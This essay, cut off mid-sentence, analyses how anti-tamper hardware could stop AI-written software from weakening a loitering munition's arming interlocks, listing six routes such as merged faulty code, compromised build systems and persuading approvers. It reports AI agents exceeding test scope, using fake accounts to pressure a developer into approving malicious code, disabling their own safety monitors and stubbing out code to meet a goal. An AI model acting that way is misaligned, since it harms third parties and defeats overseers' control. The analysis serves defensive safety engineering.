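# Using anti-tamper hardware to stop AI-written software from changing weapon safety interlocks

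## What anti-tamper protects and what a weapon interlock does

Anti-tamper is military engineering that aims to prevent or delay the exploitation of critical technology in a weapon, especially a weapon in an adversary's hands. A safety interlock blocks a dangerous action until set conditions hold. Examples include the switch that stops a microwave oven from running with its door open and the device that stops a warhead from exploding on its launcher.

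A modern guided weapon runs on code that its owner expects to update, and the US military now encourages its developers to write code with AI. An AI-originated change is a change to code, configuration or data that an AI system wrote, approved, signed or delivered. If such a change could reach the part of a weapon that governs when the warhead may detonate, a simple coding error could remove a protection that the launch crew depends on. Anti-tamper engineers already build hardware that resists alteration, which raises the question of whether their methods could stop any software from changing an interlock.

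The example here is a notional loitering munition, a small winged drone with a warhead. A crew launches it from a tube, and it circles over an area until it finds a target and dives on it. Protecting its secrets from theft requires different measures from keeping its safety interlock intact.

### The secrets in a captured weapon

*The Role and Nature of Anti-Tamper Techniques in U.S. Defense Acquisition* (Huber and Scott, 1999) describes a hypothetical unmanned aircraft that crashes in enemy territory with an undamaged air-to-air missile in its weapons bay. The missile defeats the enemy's jamming only because of special algorithms in its processor. If the enemy copies the program from the processor, its engineers can update their jammers, and the missile soon loses its advantage. The Soviet Union had already done something similar with the American AIM-9 missile, which appeared in the 1950s.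 It acquired the technology and reverse-engineered it into a clone, which NATO called the Atoll.

The Department of Defense's anti-tamper program website describes anti-tamper as the systems engineering that prevents or delays exploitation of "critical program information" in US weapons. The department's Directive 5200.47E, *Anti-Tamper (AT)* (2015), lists three things this work is meant to impede: the development of countermeasures, unintended technology transfer, and "alteration of a system due to reverse engineering." Only the alteration clause concerns changing a weapon, as opposed to copying or defeating it, and it covers only changes that somebody makes after first working out how the weapon functions.

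The Department of Defense's *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification and Protection* (2015) defines CPI narrowly, as elements of US capability that give the warfighter a technical advantage and whose compromise would undermine US military preeminence. These can include algorithms and particular pieces of hardware. The level of protection depends largely on the estimated consequence of compromise and the estimated exposure. Consequence covers how much advantage the United States would lose and what it would take to regain it. Exposure is the likelihood that an adversary gets hold of the finished weapon.

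In *Critical Program Information (CPI) Identification Update*, Woods (2023), the Pentagon's director of anti-tamper, listed waypoints, target location data and unmodified commercial technology among the things that are not CPI. Woods also counted more than 100 Defense Department issuances that use the term CPI, with several definitions among them. Some programs have no CPI, according to the Defense Acquisition University's *Critical Program Information Risk Assessment*.

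Engineers protect CPI in four ways, which the Department of Defense labels deter, impede, detect and respond. Deterrent measures discourage an adversary from trying to tamper. According to Huber and Scott, US policy is to acknowledge that weapons contain anti-tamper measures but reveal nothing about their details, so an adversary has to guess the consequences of opening a weapon. Impeding measures slow tampering down, for instance with a chip coating that nobody can remove without badly damaging the circuit underneath. Detection measures register that tampering has begun, as a sensor does when someone lifts the lid of a sealed box. Response measures act on that detection, most simply by having a component destroy itself when the sensor trips.

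Huber and Scott conceded that no anti-tamper technique is foolproof, and they weighed the cost of protection against the number of years it would last. If the commercial market will match a special chip within three to five years, heavy spending to protect it makes little sense. Five years of protection for $10 million may be poor value for a program with a total development budget of $50 million. This reasoning is sound for military secrets, which lose their value over time and so don't need permanent protection. It applies poorly to an interlock, which has to work on the last munition in the stockpile as well as on the first.

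### From safe to armed

A warhead's main charge is deliberately hard to set off. A small, sensitive detonator starts the explosion, and a booster charge strengthens it enough to set off the main charge. Engineers call this sequence the explosive train, and the safe-and-arm device interrupts it. In the traditional design, a solid barrier stands between the detonator and the booster, so the warhead stays inert even if the detonator fires by accident. A lock holds the barrier in place, and the firing circuit stays open.

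The loitering munition would arm roughly as follows. Before launch, it is in a safe state, and the warhead cannot detonate even on command. At launch, the device senses something that ordinary handling does not produce, such as a strong, sustained acceleration, and releases a lock. It then waits until the munition is far enough from the crew. Some devices time the flight, while others calculate the distance by integrating measured acceleration twice. For example, a munition that starts from rest and accelerates at a steady 50 meters per second squared for two seconds travels ½ × 50 × 2² = 100 meters. Once the distance passes a threshold, which designers base on the warhead's damage radius, the device moves the barrier aside and closes the circuit.

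The munition is now armed, which means only that it can detonate. A separate signal from the fuze, on impact or near the target, sets off the detonator.

Newer electronic devices have no moving barrier. They use a detonator that responds only to a large and very specific pulse of energy, and several switches block that energy until the device has sensed the right conditions. Fuze design standards govern how independent those conditions must be. The move to electronics matters because the logic that operates the switches may sit in a programmable chip, whereas a steel barrier contains no code.

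The constraints discussed so far are arming constraints, the conditions that must hold before a weapon can detonate or fire. A targeting constraint limits where, when or against what the weapon may be used. The two need different information. Launch and distance flown are physical facts about the munition itself, so a small circuit with its own accelerometer can measure them, and the threshold can stay the same for every flight. Determining whether the munition is inside its permitted area, or whether the vehicle below is a tank or a tractor, requires maps, satellite positioning and image recognition, and commanders change the permitted values from one mission to the next.

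Targeting constraints also fit poorly into the current anti-tamper program. A no-strike boundary takes the form of a list of coordinates. Woods did not mention boundaries by name, but they probably would not count as CPI, since waypoints and target locations do not.

### Where software sits in the munition

The mission computer is the updatable computer that runs navigation, perception and targeting software. It gains the most from frequent updates, and most AI-written code would naturally end up there.

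Firmware is software stored in a device's own memory that controls its basic functions, such as reading a sensor or starting up a processor. Manufacturers can often rewrite it after delivery, which makes faults easier to fix but also creates a write path, meaning any electrical or procedural route for changing a device's contents.

Write protection closes such a route by blocking changes to the memory. Its effectiveness depends on what controls it. If software can switch the protection on, software can often switch it off, but it cannot undo protection set by permanently breaking a connection inside the chip.

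A hardware root of trust is a component that software cannot alter and that checks other code before that code runs. Typically, it checks the digital signature on the first piece of start-up code, which then checks the next piece, and so on. This process is called secure boot. The developer keeps the signing key, the secret number that produces a valid signature, and whoever controls that key can produce code that the device will accept.

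A safety processor is a separate circuit or processor whose only task is to enforce the interlock. In the loitering munition, it would sit between the mission computer and the firing circuit and have its own sensors. The mission computer could send it a request to arm but could not arm the warhead directly.

### Holding the device, holding the keys

Anti-tamper mainly guards secrets against someone who holds the device but lacks the keys. Protecting an interlock from AI-originated changes instead means preserving its integrity, so that the constraint stays as its designers made it. Secrecy hardly matters, because the launch crew would be in no more danger if an enemy published the munition's arming distance. The threat also differs, because the change may arrive with a valid signature, through the same channel as every legitimate update, on a munition that has never left its owner's depot.

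That channel has official backing. Under *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction from the Department of War (the renamed Department of Defense), military organizations should use AI to modernize software and deliver it faster. The instruction classes AI-generated code as unverified input and requires human review and approval of AI-generated changes to safety-critical functions, so a person should review any AI-written change to an interlock before it ships. This procedural safeguard is useful, but a reviewer can miss a subtle fault, and the rule applies only if someone has recognized that the change affects a safety function. Once a faulty change is approved and signed, the munition cannot distinguish it from a sound one.

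Deter, impede, detect and respond do very little when the weapon's own maintainer sends the update. There is no adversary to deter, and the chip coating impedes no one because no one is trying to open the chip. An update through the normal connector is not a tamper event, so the lid sensor does not trigger, and a response that depends on the sensor never starts. Secure boot does not solve the problem either, because it checks who signed the code, and the right people signed it.

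The method for allocating protection also suits interlocks poorly. Exposure measures the chance that an adversary obtains the weapon, so a munition in a guarded depot scores low even though it may receive new software every month. Consequence of compromise measures lost military advantage, which would be small for a safe-and-arm device of ordinary design. A program manager could follow the CPI rules fully and still leave the interlock with no anti-tamper protection, because the rules exist to protect something else.

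Anti-tamper hardware does carry over to interlocks. Anti-tamper engineers design for a skilled opponent who has the weapon on a laboratory bench and plenty of time. Memory that resists alteration by that opponent may well resist a software update too, provided its designers left no write path open for the maintainer. That condition is hard to meet, because the owner of a weapon usually wants to be able to fix it, and ordinary anti-tamper offers no reason to give up that ability.

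### The wording of Directive 3000.09

Using anti-tamper for weapon safety may sound like a new proposal, but the link has been in US policy since 2012. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), or Directive 3000.09, set rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further human input, and for semi-autonomous ones, which engage targets that an operator has selected. It listed anti-tamper mechanisms right beside "safeties." The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced that text, kept the pairing and changed the words around it. (A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive again, according to the think tank CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*.)

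| | 2012 text | 2023 text |
|---|---|---|
| Measures in the design | "Safeties, anti-tamper mechanisms, and information assurance" | "System safety, anti-tamper mechanisms, and cybersecurity" |
| Companion rules | Directive 8500.01E, on information assurance | Instruction 8500.01, on cybersecurity, and Military Standard 882E, on system safety |
| Interference to guard against | "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" | "unauthorized parties interfering with the operation of the system" |
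| Definition of anti-tamper | None | None |

The newer wording suits interlocks somewhat better because an intruder can interfere with a weapon without taking control of it, for example by loosening a single arming condition. For autonomous weapons that need senior approval, both versions require top officials to check the anti-tamper measures before formal development and again before fielding.

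The 2023 definition of "failure" is broader still, covering software coding errors and supply chain infiltration as well as enemy attack. Reviewers must verify that the design, including its anti-tamper mechanisms, minimizes the probability and consequences of failures. Read literally, this makes anti-tamper part of the defense against the maintainer's own bad code, though it is much less clear whether the drafters intended that.

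The 2023 directive does not define anti-tamper in its glossary or cite Directive 5200.47E. Its closest link to that policy is a reference to Instruction 5000.83, which covers technology and program protection in general. One contractor could take anti-tamper in its CPI sense, encrypt the target-recognition algorithm, and argue that this satisfies the anti-tamper requirement, even though any update can rewrite the interlock. Another could interpret the requirement more broadly and build an interlock that no update can change. The directive calls for "appropriate" mechanisms without specifying how strong they must be or which functions they must protect. An authorized developer who ships a harmful update is not an unauthorized party on any ordinary reading, but the directive's separate concern with unintended engagements would still apply.

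However, tests must also have shown, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the system fast enough to correct unintended behavior. A munition would fail this requirement if none of its software could be changed, but one with an updatable mission computer and a fixed interlock should pass unless the unintended behavior is in the interlock.

The rules for nuclear weapons are much more exact. The Department of the Air Force's *Safety Design Criteria for Nuclear Weapon Systems Software* (2020), or DAFMAN 91-119, covers software and programmable chips that handle the data used to target, arm, launch or make safe a nuclear weapon. It requires program offices to trace each such signal from the human who intends it to its effect on the weapon. The manual does not cover conventional loitering munitions, but its requirements are a useful benchmark for them because the engineering problem is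 similar.

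## Listing the ways AI-written software could change an interlock

An AI-originated change could reach the loitering munition's interlock by six routes. Each requires different access. Some introduce the change years before the munition is built, while others work only once it has power.

Three kinds of hardware might stop AI-written software from changing an interlock: a root of trust, permanent write protection, and a separate safety processor that holds the interlock and has as few connections to the mission computer as possible.

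### Six routes

The most ordinary route is for an AI to write faulty code and a person to merge it (accept it into the official version of the program). The AI only needs to be able to submit a change, and the reviewer has to miss the fault. Suppose a developer asks an AI to tidy the arming code, and the new version starts measuring distance when the munition powers up instead of when it launches. Accelerometers have small constant errors. An error of 0.01 meters per second squared, integrated twice over ten minutes in the launch tube, gives a false distance of ½ × 0.01 × 600² = 1,800 meters. If the arming threshold were 100 meters, the software would calculate that the munition had passed it before launch, and the munition would arm as soon as it left the tube.

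The root of trust would accept this code, as it would any signed update. Permanent write protection would keep it out of munitions whose memory the factory had already locked, but not out of the next batch. Separation would help only if the fault were in the mission computer's code, because that code would then have no part in measuring the arming distance.

An AI agent, a model that carries out long tasks using tools such as a command line, could bypass the reviewer if it had access to the build or signing system. The build system turns source code into finished firmware, so an agent that can alter its output can add code that no reviewer sees. If the signing system signs whatever the build system sends, the agent doesn't need to read the signing key. A root of trust stops an agent that can alter firmware but can't get it signed, so its protection depends heavily on the signing controls.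 Write protection and separation work against this kind of change as they do against merged code.

Software on the mission computer could also interfere with the safety processor while the weapon is running. The two are always connected, because the mission computer has to be able to request arming. Careless wiring may add other connections, such as shared memory or a maintenance line that can reprogram the safety processor. A malformed request might crash the safety processor or put it into a state that its designers never tested. The root of trust is little help, since it checks code before the code runs and doesn't monitor it afterward. Write protection preserves the stored program, but the processor records whether launch has happened in working memory, which must stay writable. The main defense is to separate the safety processor from the mission computer, and its strength depends on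 how narrow the connection between them is.

Changed data can defeat an interlock even if the code stays the same. If someone loads a calibration value that doubles the accelerometer's reading, the safety processor will calculate 100 meters when the munition has flown only 50. Changing maps or target libraries requires access to the planning system or the equipment that loads the munition before a mission, while live sensor inputs can be changed by influencing what the sensor picks up.

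The root of trust can check signatures on data files, but a valid signature doesn't show that a map's no-strike boundary is correct. Write protection suits a calibration value, which the factory can measure once and lock, but not a boundary that commanders redraw for each mission. Separating the safety processor from the mission computer protects the arming distance if the safety processor has its own accelerometer. It does much less to protect targeting constraints, which depend on maps and images that the mission computer handles.

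An AI could also change an interlock through the tools used to make it. A compiler translates source code into the instructions that a processor runs, and chip designers use similar tools to turn a written description of a circuit into a chip layout. To alter either tool, or the chip design itself, an AI would need access long before production. Reviewers would find nothing wrong with the source code, and the developer would then sign the faulty output. Write protection would make the fault permanent. Separation would help only if the developer built the safety processor and the mission computer with different tools, so that one bad compiler could not affect both.

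Finally, an AI could persuade or mislead authorized people into altering the interlock. It needs only a way to communicate with them. It might write a test summary that understates a danger, or argue that the program should relax the interlock because it causes too many duds. No hardware check can detect this, since the people making the change are entitled to make it. Permanent write protection at least forces them to replace a physical part in existing munitions, which takes longer than sending an update and involves more people.

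| Route | Access it needs | Does a root of trust block it? | Does permanent write protection block it? | Does separation block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written code that a human merges | Ability to submit code, and a reviewer who misses the fault | No | Yes in locked munitions, no in later batches | Only if the fault is in mission software |
| Agent in the build or signing system | Login or permission to run jobs there | Only if the agent cannot obtain a signature | Yes in locked munitions, no in later batches | Only if the change is to mission software |
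| Mission computer acting on the safety processor | Running code and a connection | No | Protects the stored program, not working memory | Mostly, if the connection is narrow |
| Changed data | Planning or loading equipment, or influence over a sensor | Only for signed files, and not if the signed data is wrong | Only for values that never change | Yes for arming distance, mostly no for targeting |
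| Changed compiler or chip design | Development tools or design files before production | No | No, it preserves the fault | Only if the two sides use different tools |
| Persuading or misleading people | A way to reach someone with authority | No | Partly, since people must replace parts | No |

Secure boot, which many developers would try first, helps least because most AI-originated changes would carry a valid signature. Write protection helps much more, but how much depends on when the factory applies it. Before then, a bad merge, a compromised build, a faulty compiler or a misled manager can put a fault into the interlock, and write protection then keeps it there. Engineers therefore have to make sure the interlock program is correct before locking it. Afterward, they have to limit how the mission computer and its data can affect the program, even though its code no longer changes.

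The routes can also combine. For example, a bug that a reviewer merges into the mission software may do no harm until the mission computer sends the safety processor a request that the processor can't handle.

### How much code one engineer can now produce

AI can now write so much code that it strains the human review required by the Department of War's instruction. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes converting Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. Sumner works at Anthropic, which owns Bun, and used a pre-release version of the company's Claude Fable 5 model. One engineer, supervising up to 64 copies of Claude at a time, ported about 535,000 lines in 11 days, or about 48,600 lines a day. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year.

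Suppose a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour for eight hours a day, or 1,600 lines a day. Keeping up with 48,600 lines a day would take about 30 reviewers. The Rust version was also longer than the original, and the final change added 1,009,272 lines, which one reviewer would need about 630 working days to read. The reading speed is an assumption, but at twice that speed the review would still take more than a year.

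Sumner instead had two other copies of Claude check each change. They saw only the change and were told to assume it was wrong. Sumner also read a good deal of the code himself and checked that the reviewing copies were catching real discrepancies. Before the merge, the new version had to pass Bun's entire test suite, which had about a million individual checks.

The port went well by ordinary software standards. The AI reviewers caught memory errors in code that compiled cleanly and looked plausible, and the new version of Bun fixes 128 bugs from the old one. The port is also known to have broken 19 things that used to work, and the team has fixed them all.

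Some of the mistakes would be alarming in an interlock, though. In one, the AI carried over a line that both checked a result and did necessary work. Rust removes that kind of check from release builds, so the work silently stopped happening there, while the debug build behaved correctly. A munition's arming code with the same fault could pass its bench tests but skip a step in the field.

In another regression, the AI used a placeholder of 64 where the original program had 2,048, and commented that a later phase would supply the real number. This cut the number of long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects hit the limit. An arming distance is also a number in a program, and a placeholder there could easily look reasonable to a reviewer.

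At an earlier stage, Sumner asked Claude to get every part of the program to compile. Claude took this to mean that it should replace functions that had errors with stubs, empty stand-ins that let the rest of the program build. Sumner changed the instructions, and the behavior stopped within hours. In the munition, a stub in place of the launch check might return "yes" every time.

Human review of an interlock can still be practical because the code can be very short. At 200 lines an hour, one person could read a 2,000-line safety processor program in ten hours, and a second person could then repeat the review. Volume becomes a serious problem when the interlock shares a program with navigation and perception, because a reviewer then can't tell which of the day's 48,600 lines might affect it. This is a good reason to keep the interlock separate even if nobody ever attacks the munition.

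Bun was also a favorable case because the old program and its tests already defined the correct behavior for the AI to match. A new targeting feature for a munition would have no such reference.

### Getting into the build system

Developers may give an AI agent access to the build system. An agent without that access would have to break into the contractor's network first. The best evidence on whether it could comes from *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). The paper covers tests of three OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that AISI designed with no deliberate way in.

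The fictional company does sensitive commercial research, and its network separates research, management and ordinary office systems. Zorz (2026) explains in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that the models started with a connection to the network but no login credentials. Their goal was administrative control of the research systems, and AISI gave them no guidance on how to get it.

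Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs on a network that AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 of its runs that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, and its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) notes that no model had completed an AISI simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended network until April 2026.

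The test conditions favored the models in several ways. AISI had disabled the models' cyber safeguards. The network ran automated protection on individual machines, but no person or AI was watching for intruders. Zorz also lists some Windows protections that AISI had turned off for technical reasons, software patches from before September 2026, and a setup error that gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. However, AISI thinks larger budgets, better supporting software or a human guide could have improved the results.

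AISI cautions that Zero Energy had no cloud services, which is unusual for a company today. This may matter less for weapons contractors than for most organizations, because a contractor that handles classified work may well keep its development network on its own premises. But such a network might also have no internet connection and have staff who monitor it, and Zero Energy tested neither defense.

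Results on other targets were more mixed. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the AI security company Irregular, reports tests against real software and hardware. GPT-6 Astra solved 63% of the challenges that Irregular rated easy and 39% of those it rated hard, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 14% and 17%. Neither model solved any in the "Elite" category.

Safeguards also help when they are on. When OpenAI measured how often its models refuse attempts to trick them into helping with forbidden cyber tasks, the rate rose from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for Astra. Refusals help against an outsider who misuses a public model, but much less against an agent that already has permission to work on the contractor's build system, because changing firmware there would look like its normal job.

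A model that controlled a company's network could gain access to the firmware for the next production batch, the tools that compile it, and perhaps the system that signs it. That control would not let the model rewrite memory that the factory had permanently locked.

### Mistakes and subversion

An honest error is a failed attempt to do what the developers wanted. In deliberate subversion, an AI would try to weaken the interlock while knowing that the developers didn't want this. Independent reviewers and varied tests have a fair chance of finding errors, because nobody chose where to put them. Subversion would be harder to find, since the AI would put the change where reviewers were least likely to look and might behave well whenever it suspected a test.

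The Bun regressions all look like honest errors, and a more serious set of incidents probably began with a mistake too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during cybersecurity evaluations. According to its instructions, Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. An agent working on weapon software could similarly mistake the real build server for a practice copy.

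Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases as severe. This suggests that such incidents are rare but doesn't prove it, because automated filters chose which transcripts got a closer look, and an earlier, narrower search had missed one of the four.

Claude Mythos 5's actions in a separate AISI test are harder to attribute to error. The task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. The model used fake accounts to pressure a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people or organizations in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately left internet access on and switched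 off the model's cyber safeguards. AISI reports that the whole exercise involved seven models and 122 runs.

This is the closest real case to an AI misleading people into changing an interlock, since the model targeted the person who could approve its code. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* describes another sign of this behavior, in which OpenAI's model tried to compromise software at its source during tests.

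Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The improvement may come from better training, or the newer models may have been more aware of being evaluated. If awareness explains the improvement, a weapon program could not rely on an agent's good record in tests.

OpenAI's agents also weakened the company's internal safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that the company has not determined whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or had a tendency to evade oversight.

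METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, gave a more reassuring assessment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) considered Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning goals or behavior that conflict with what their developers intend. Their best guess was that the claim was right. However, they gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of safeguards or alignment training. They also worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed publication, though it made no redactions.

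Permanent write protection has the advantage of blocking careless and malicious updates alike, so no one has to determine what the AI intended. Before the factory applies the lock, though, intent matters, because reviewers who expect only honest errors may not check the software thoroughly enough.

### What carries over to weapons

All of these cases come from civilian software or tests on simulated company networks. The Department of War encourages AI coding, but that doesn't show how much weapon code AI has written, so the amount is best treated as unknown rather than zero.

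The civilian evidence applies most directly to weapons in the case of merged code. Developers of munition software are also tempted to accept plausible code they haven't fully read, and a dropped check or leftover placeholder would work the same way in a munition as it did in Bun. The evidence is less direct for an agent breaking into a contractor's build system, because Zero Energy only resembles such a network. The evidence for persuasion comes mainly from tests with safeguards off, and officers and engineers in a formal approval process may be harder to pressure than one developer on the internet.

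The other three routes are mostly conjecture. None of the incidents above involved an AI that altered a compiler or a chip design, corrupted a weapon's mission data, or used the mission computer to attack a separate safety processor. Engineers still have good reason to defend against these routes, since the access they require exists and a fault in a compiler or chip would be very hard to find later. But a program with limited money should probably deal with unintentional errors in merged code first, because AI coding tools already produce them and they require no special access.

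A program office could also replace some of the conjecture by measuring how much of its interlock code came from an AI. In Bun's records, many changes carry a label naming the AI review that prompted them. A weapon contract could require a similar label on every change that an AI wrote or approved, and the name of the person who accepted it.

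## Deciding which constraints can be fixed before deployment

Permanent write protection locks in any mistakes in an interlock, so before choosing a chip, engineers have to decide which constraints to make permanent. A constraint is a good candidate if it passes three tests.

A constraint can be fixed before deployment only if someone can state it exactly enough that two engineers who read it would build circuits that behave the same way. "At least 100 meters from the launch tube" meets this test, but "a safe distance from friendly troops" does not, because someone would still have to decide which troops count and how far is safe.

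The safety processor must also be able to sense the condition with a simple device such as a clock, a switch or an accelerometer. If it needs a camera and a neural network, it depends on the same large, frequently updated software it is supposed to restrain.

The constraint must also stay right for the weapon's whole life, which may include many years in storage. If the owner can foresee having to change the constraint, the program will come under pressure to leave a write path for changing it. A constraint that fails any one of these three tests is a poor candidate.

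### Five constraints on one munition

The notional loitering munition has an electric motor, cruises at 30 meters per second and exchanges radio messages with an operator. Its safety processor has its own clock and accelerometer. The designers want to enforce five constraints.

| Constraint | Rule | Exact? | Simple to sense? | Right for life? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum arming distance | No arming within 100 meters of the launch tube | Yes | Yes, with an accelerometer | Yes, unless the warhead changes |
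| Operator consent | No arming without a valid consent message | Yes, if consent means a message | Yes, by checking a code | Probably, if consent comes at launch |
| Active life | Permanent safe state 60 minutes after launch | Yes | Yes, with a clock | Yes, unless a new battery extends the flight |
| Geographic boundary | No detonation outside a permitted area | Yes, as coordinates | No, it needs satellite navigation | Only as a wide outer limit |
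| Permitted target types | Attacks only on armored vehicles and air-defense radars | No | No | No |

US policy already has requirements similar to the middle three constraints. The Department of Defense requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete their engagements within a timeframe and geographic area that match the commander's intentions. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get further input from its operator. The policy doesn't require hardware to enforce these limits, so a weapons program could meet the requirements entirely in mission software.

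### Distance, time and consent

The arming distance is the easiest constraint to fix before deployment because the measurement is too short for much accelerometer error to build up. The constant error of 0.01 m/s² that produced a false 1,800 meters over ten minutes in the launch tube produces only ½ × 0.01 × 2² = 0.02 meters over the two seconds after launch. The threshold stays correct as long as the warhead's damage radius doesn't change. Fitting a larger warhead will require a new threshold, but the safety processor can be replaced at the same time.

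The safety processor needs only a clock to enforce the 60-minute active life. A crystal oscillator that drifts by 100 parts per million gains or loses 0.36 seconds in an hour, which is negligible here. A brief loss of power in flight is more worrying, because the processor may restart its count from zero, and the munition could then stay armed for almost two hours.

A battery that runs out doesn't have this problem, and there is a treaty precedent for relying on one. The United Nations' *Amended Protocol II* (1996), which restricts the use of mines and booby traps, requires that no more than 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft fail to destroy themselves within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that deactivates it when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. With both mechanisms, no more than one mine in 1,000 may still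 work as a mine after 120 days.

For a field of 10,000 mines, this allows up to 1,000 live mines after 30 days and up to ten after 120 days. If the self-destruct mechanism only just meets its limit, and no more mines destroy themselves after day 30, the backup may fail in at most 1% of the remaining mines, since 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001. Neither mechanism has to be extremely reliable alone. But the calculation assumes that the two don't fail for the same reason. A munition whose clock and battery cutoff both ran through one chip would lose much of the benefit.

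The protocol doesn't cover loitering munitions, but it shows that governments have been willing to legally require weapons to have built-in time limits, with numbers that engineers can test. It also forbids fitting a self-deactivating mine with an anti-handling device (one that activates when somebody tampers with the mine) that can still work after the mine no longer does. A tamper response added to a munition should follow the same principle, because one that still works after the weapon has expired could injure the people who come to clear it.

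The designers also have to choose what happens when the hour is up. A mine can destroy itself by exploding where it lies, but the munition may be over a town at minute 60. Switching to a safe state avoids an explosion there but leaves an intact warhead on the ground for someone to find. A dead battery may not be enough to make that warhead safe, because electronic detonators typically draw their firing pulse from a capacitor, which can hold its charge after the battery fails. The circuit therefore needs a component that drains the capacitor.

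A rule requiring operator consent passes the tests only if it checks for a message, not the operator's state of mind. The safety processor can block arming until it receives a code that only the operator's controller can produce, so the mission computer could relay the code but not generate one. Requiring a new code for each flight would make old messages useless without changing the rule itself.

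The timing of the operator's consent affects how long the consent rule stays appropriate. Consent at launch needs only a switch on the tube, which an enemy can't jam, but that one decision then covers an hour of flight and targets nobody has seen yet. Consent over the target covers a particular attack, but it lets an enemy disable the munition by jamming its radio. Commanders who lose many munitions that way will probably want the rule relaxed. Consent at launch is therefore safer to make permanent, and a weapons program can require later consent in software it can change.

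*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) cites permissive action links, the locks that prevent anyone from firing a nuclear weapon without authorization, as evidence that states can credibly lock certain weapons. These links restrict individuals but leave the military as a whole free to fire. A consent rule in the munition has the same limit. It also can't ensure that the operator has correct information, because the operator's screen shows whatever the mission computer sends. If faulty perception software labels a tractor as a tank, the operator may consent to attacking it, and the safety processor will accept the message as valid.

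### A fixed boundary and a false position

A boundary check tests whether a point lies inside a shape. The factory can lock that comparison permanently so that no software can alter it. But the point comes from a navigation receiver and the shape comes from a map, so the result depends on the accuracy of both, and both change constantly. An AI-originated change to the map that moved the no-strike line by ten kilometers would leave the locked logic intact but make it enforce the wrong boundary.

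The position can be wrong even if nobody has touched the weapon. Satellite-navigation signals are very weak by the time they reach the ground. A jammer drowns them out with noise, while a spoofer transmits imitations that make the receiver calculate a false position. Ukraine's Lima system does both, and may make a drone calculate that it is in South America, according to RNTF's *This Defense Makes Drones (and GPS) Think They’re in Peru* (2026).

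False position readings can also send drones across borders. Militarnyi's *From the Baltic to the Black Sea* (2026) reports that Russian jamming and spoofing from Kaliningrad affects the flight paths of Ukrainian attack drones. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) recounts how Lithuania in May described Moscow steering Ukraine's drones into the territory of NATO members. NATO scrambled jets one night in November after at least four drones strayed into Baltic airspace during Ukrainian strikes on Russia (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Spoofing won't explain every stray drone, since ordinary faults also send them off course. Still, an armed drone with a sound boundary check could have crossed those borders if its receiver gave the wrong position.

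Better equipment makes interference harder but doesn't rule it out. An antenna with several elements can become less sensitive in the direction of a jammer, and Russia has been upgrading the antennas on its Shahed attack drones. *Russia is giving its drones bigger antennas to beat Ukrainian jamming* (Livingstone, 2026) cites officials and experts who say Kyiv now needs roughly twice as many jammers to stop each upgraded drone. Encrypted military signals are also much harder to imitate than civilian ones, though an enemy can still jam them.

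The safety processor can catch crude deception by itself. Peru is about 12,000 kilometers from Ukraine, a flight of more than four days at the munition's cruising speed, so a processor with a clock could immediately reject a position in Peru. A false position that drifted by one meter per second would be much harder to notice because it would look much like the effect of a crosswind, and after an hour it would be off by 3.6 kilometers.

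The accelerometer can't track position accurately over so long a flight. The same sensor error that put the measured distance off by two centimeters during arming would put it off by ½ × 0.01 × 3,600² = 64,800 meters after an hour. Much better inertial sensors exist, but they are expensive for a weapon that flies once. A dedicated satellite receiver would at least stop the mission computer from supplying a false position, but it would add a good deal of firmware to the protected part of the weapon, and somebody would have to lock and review that too.

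The munition also needs a rule for when it has no trustworthy position. If the rule is "stay armed unless the position is outside the boundary," simple jamming defeats it, because the munition can't detect that it has crossed the boundary. If the rule is "disarm unless the position is inside," an enemy has to forge a believable position to make the munition arm in the wrong place. Patell and Guest suggest that blocking a signal may be easier than fabricating a valid one, which favors the stricter rule. Under that rule, however, anyone with a jammer can disable the weapon. That failure is acceptable for safety, but it may not be acceptable to a crew that needs the munition to work.

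### An outer limit and an inner one

A program doesn't have to choose between a boundary that nobody can change and one that anybody with the loading equipment can change. It can lock a wide outer limit at the factory and let commanders load a narrower one for each mission. The safety processor permits detonation only where both limits do:

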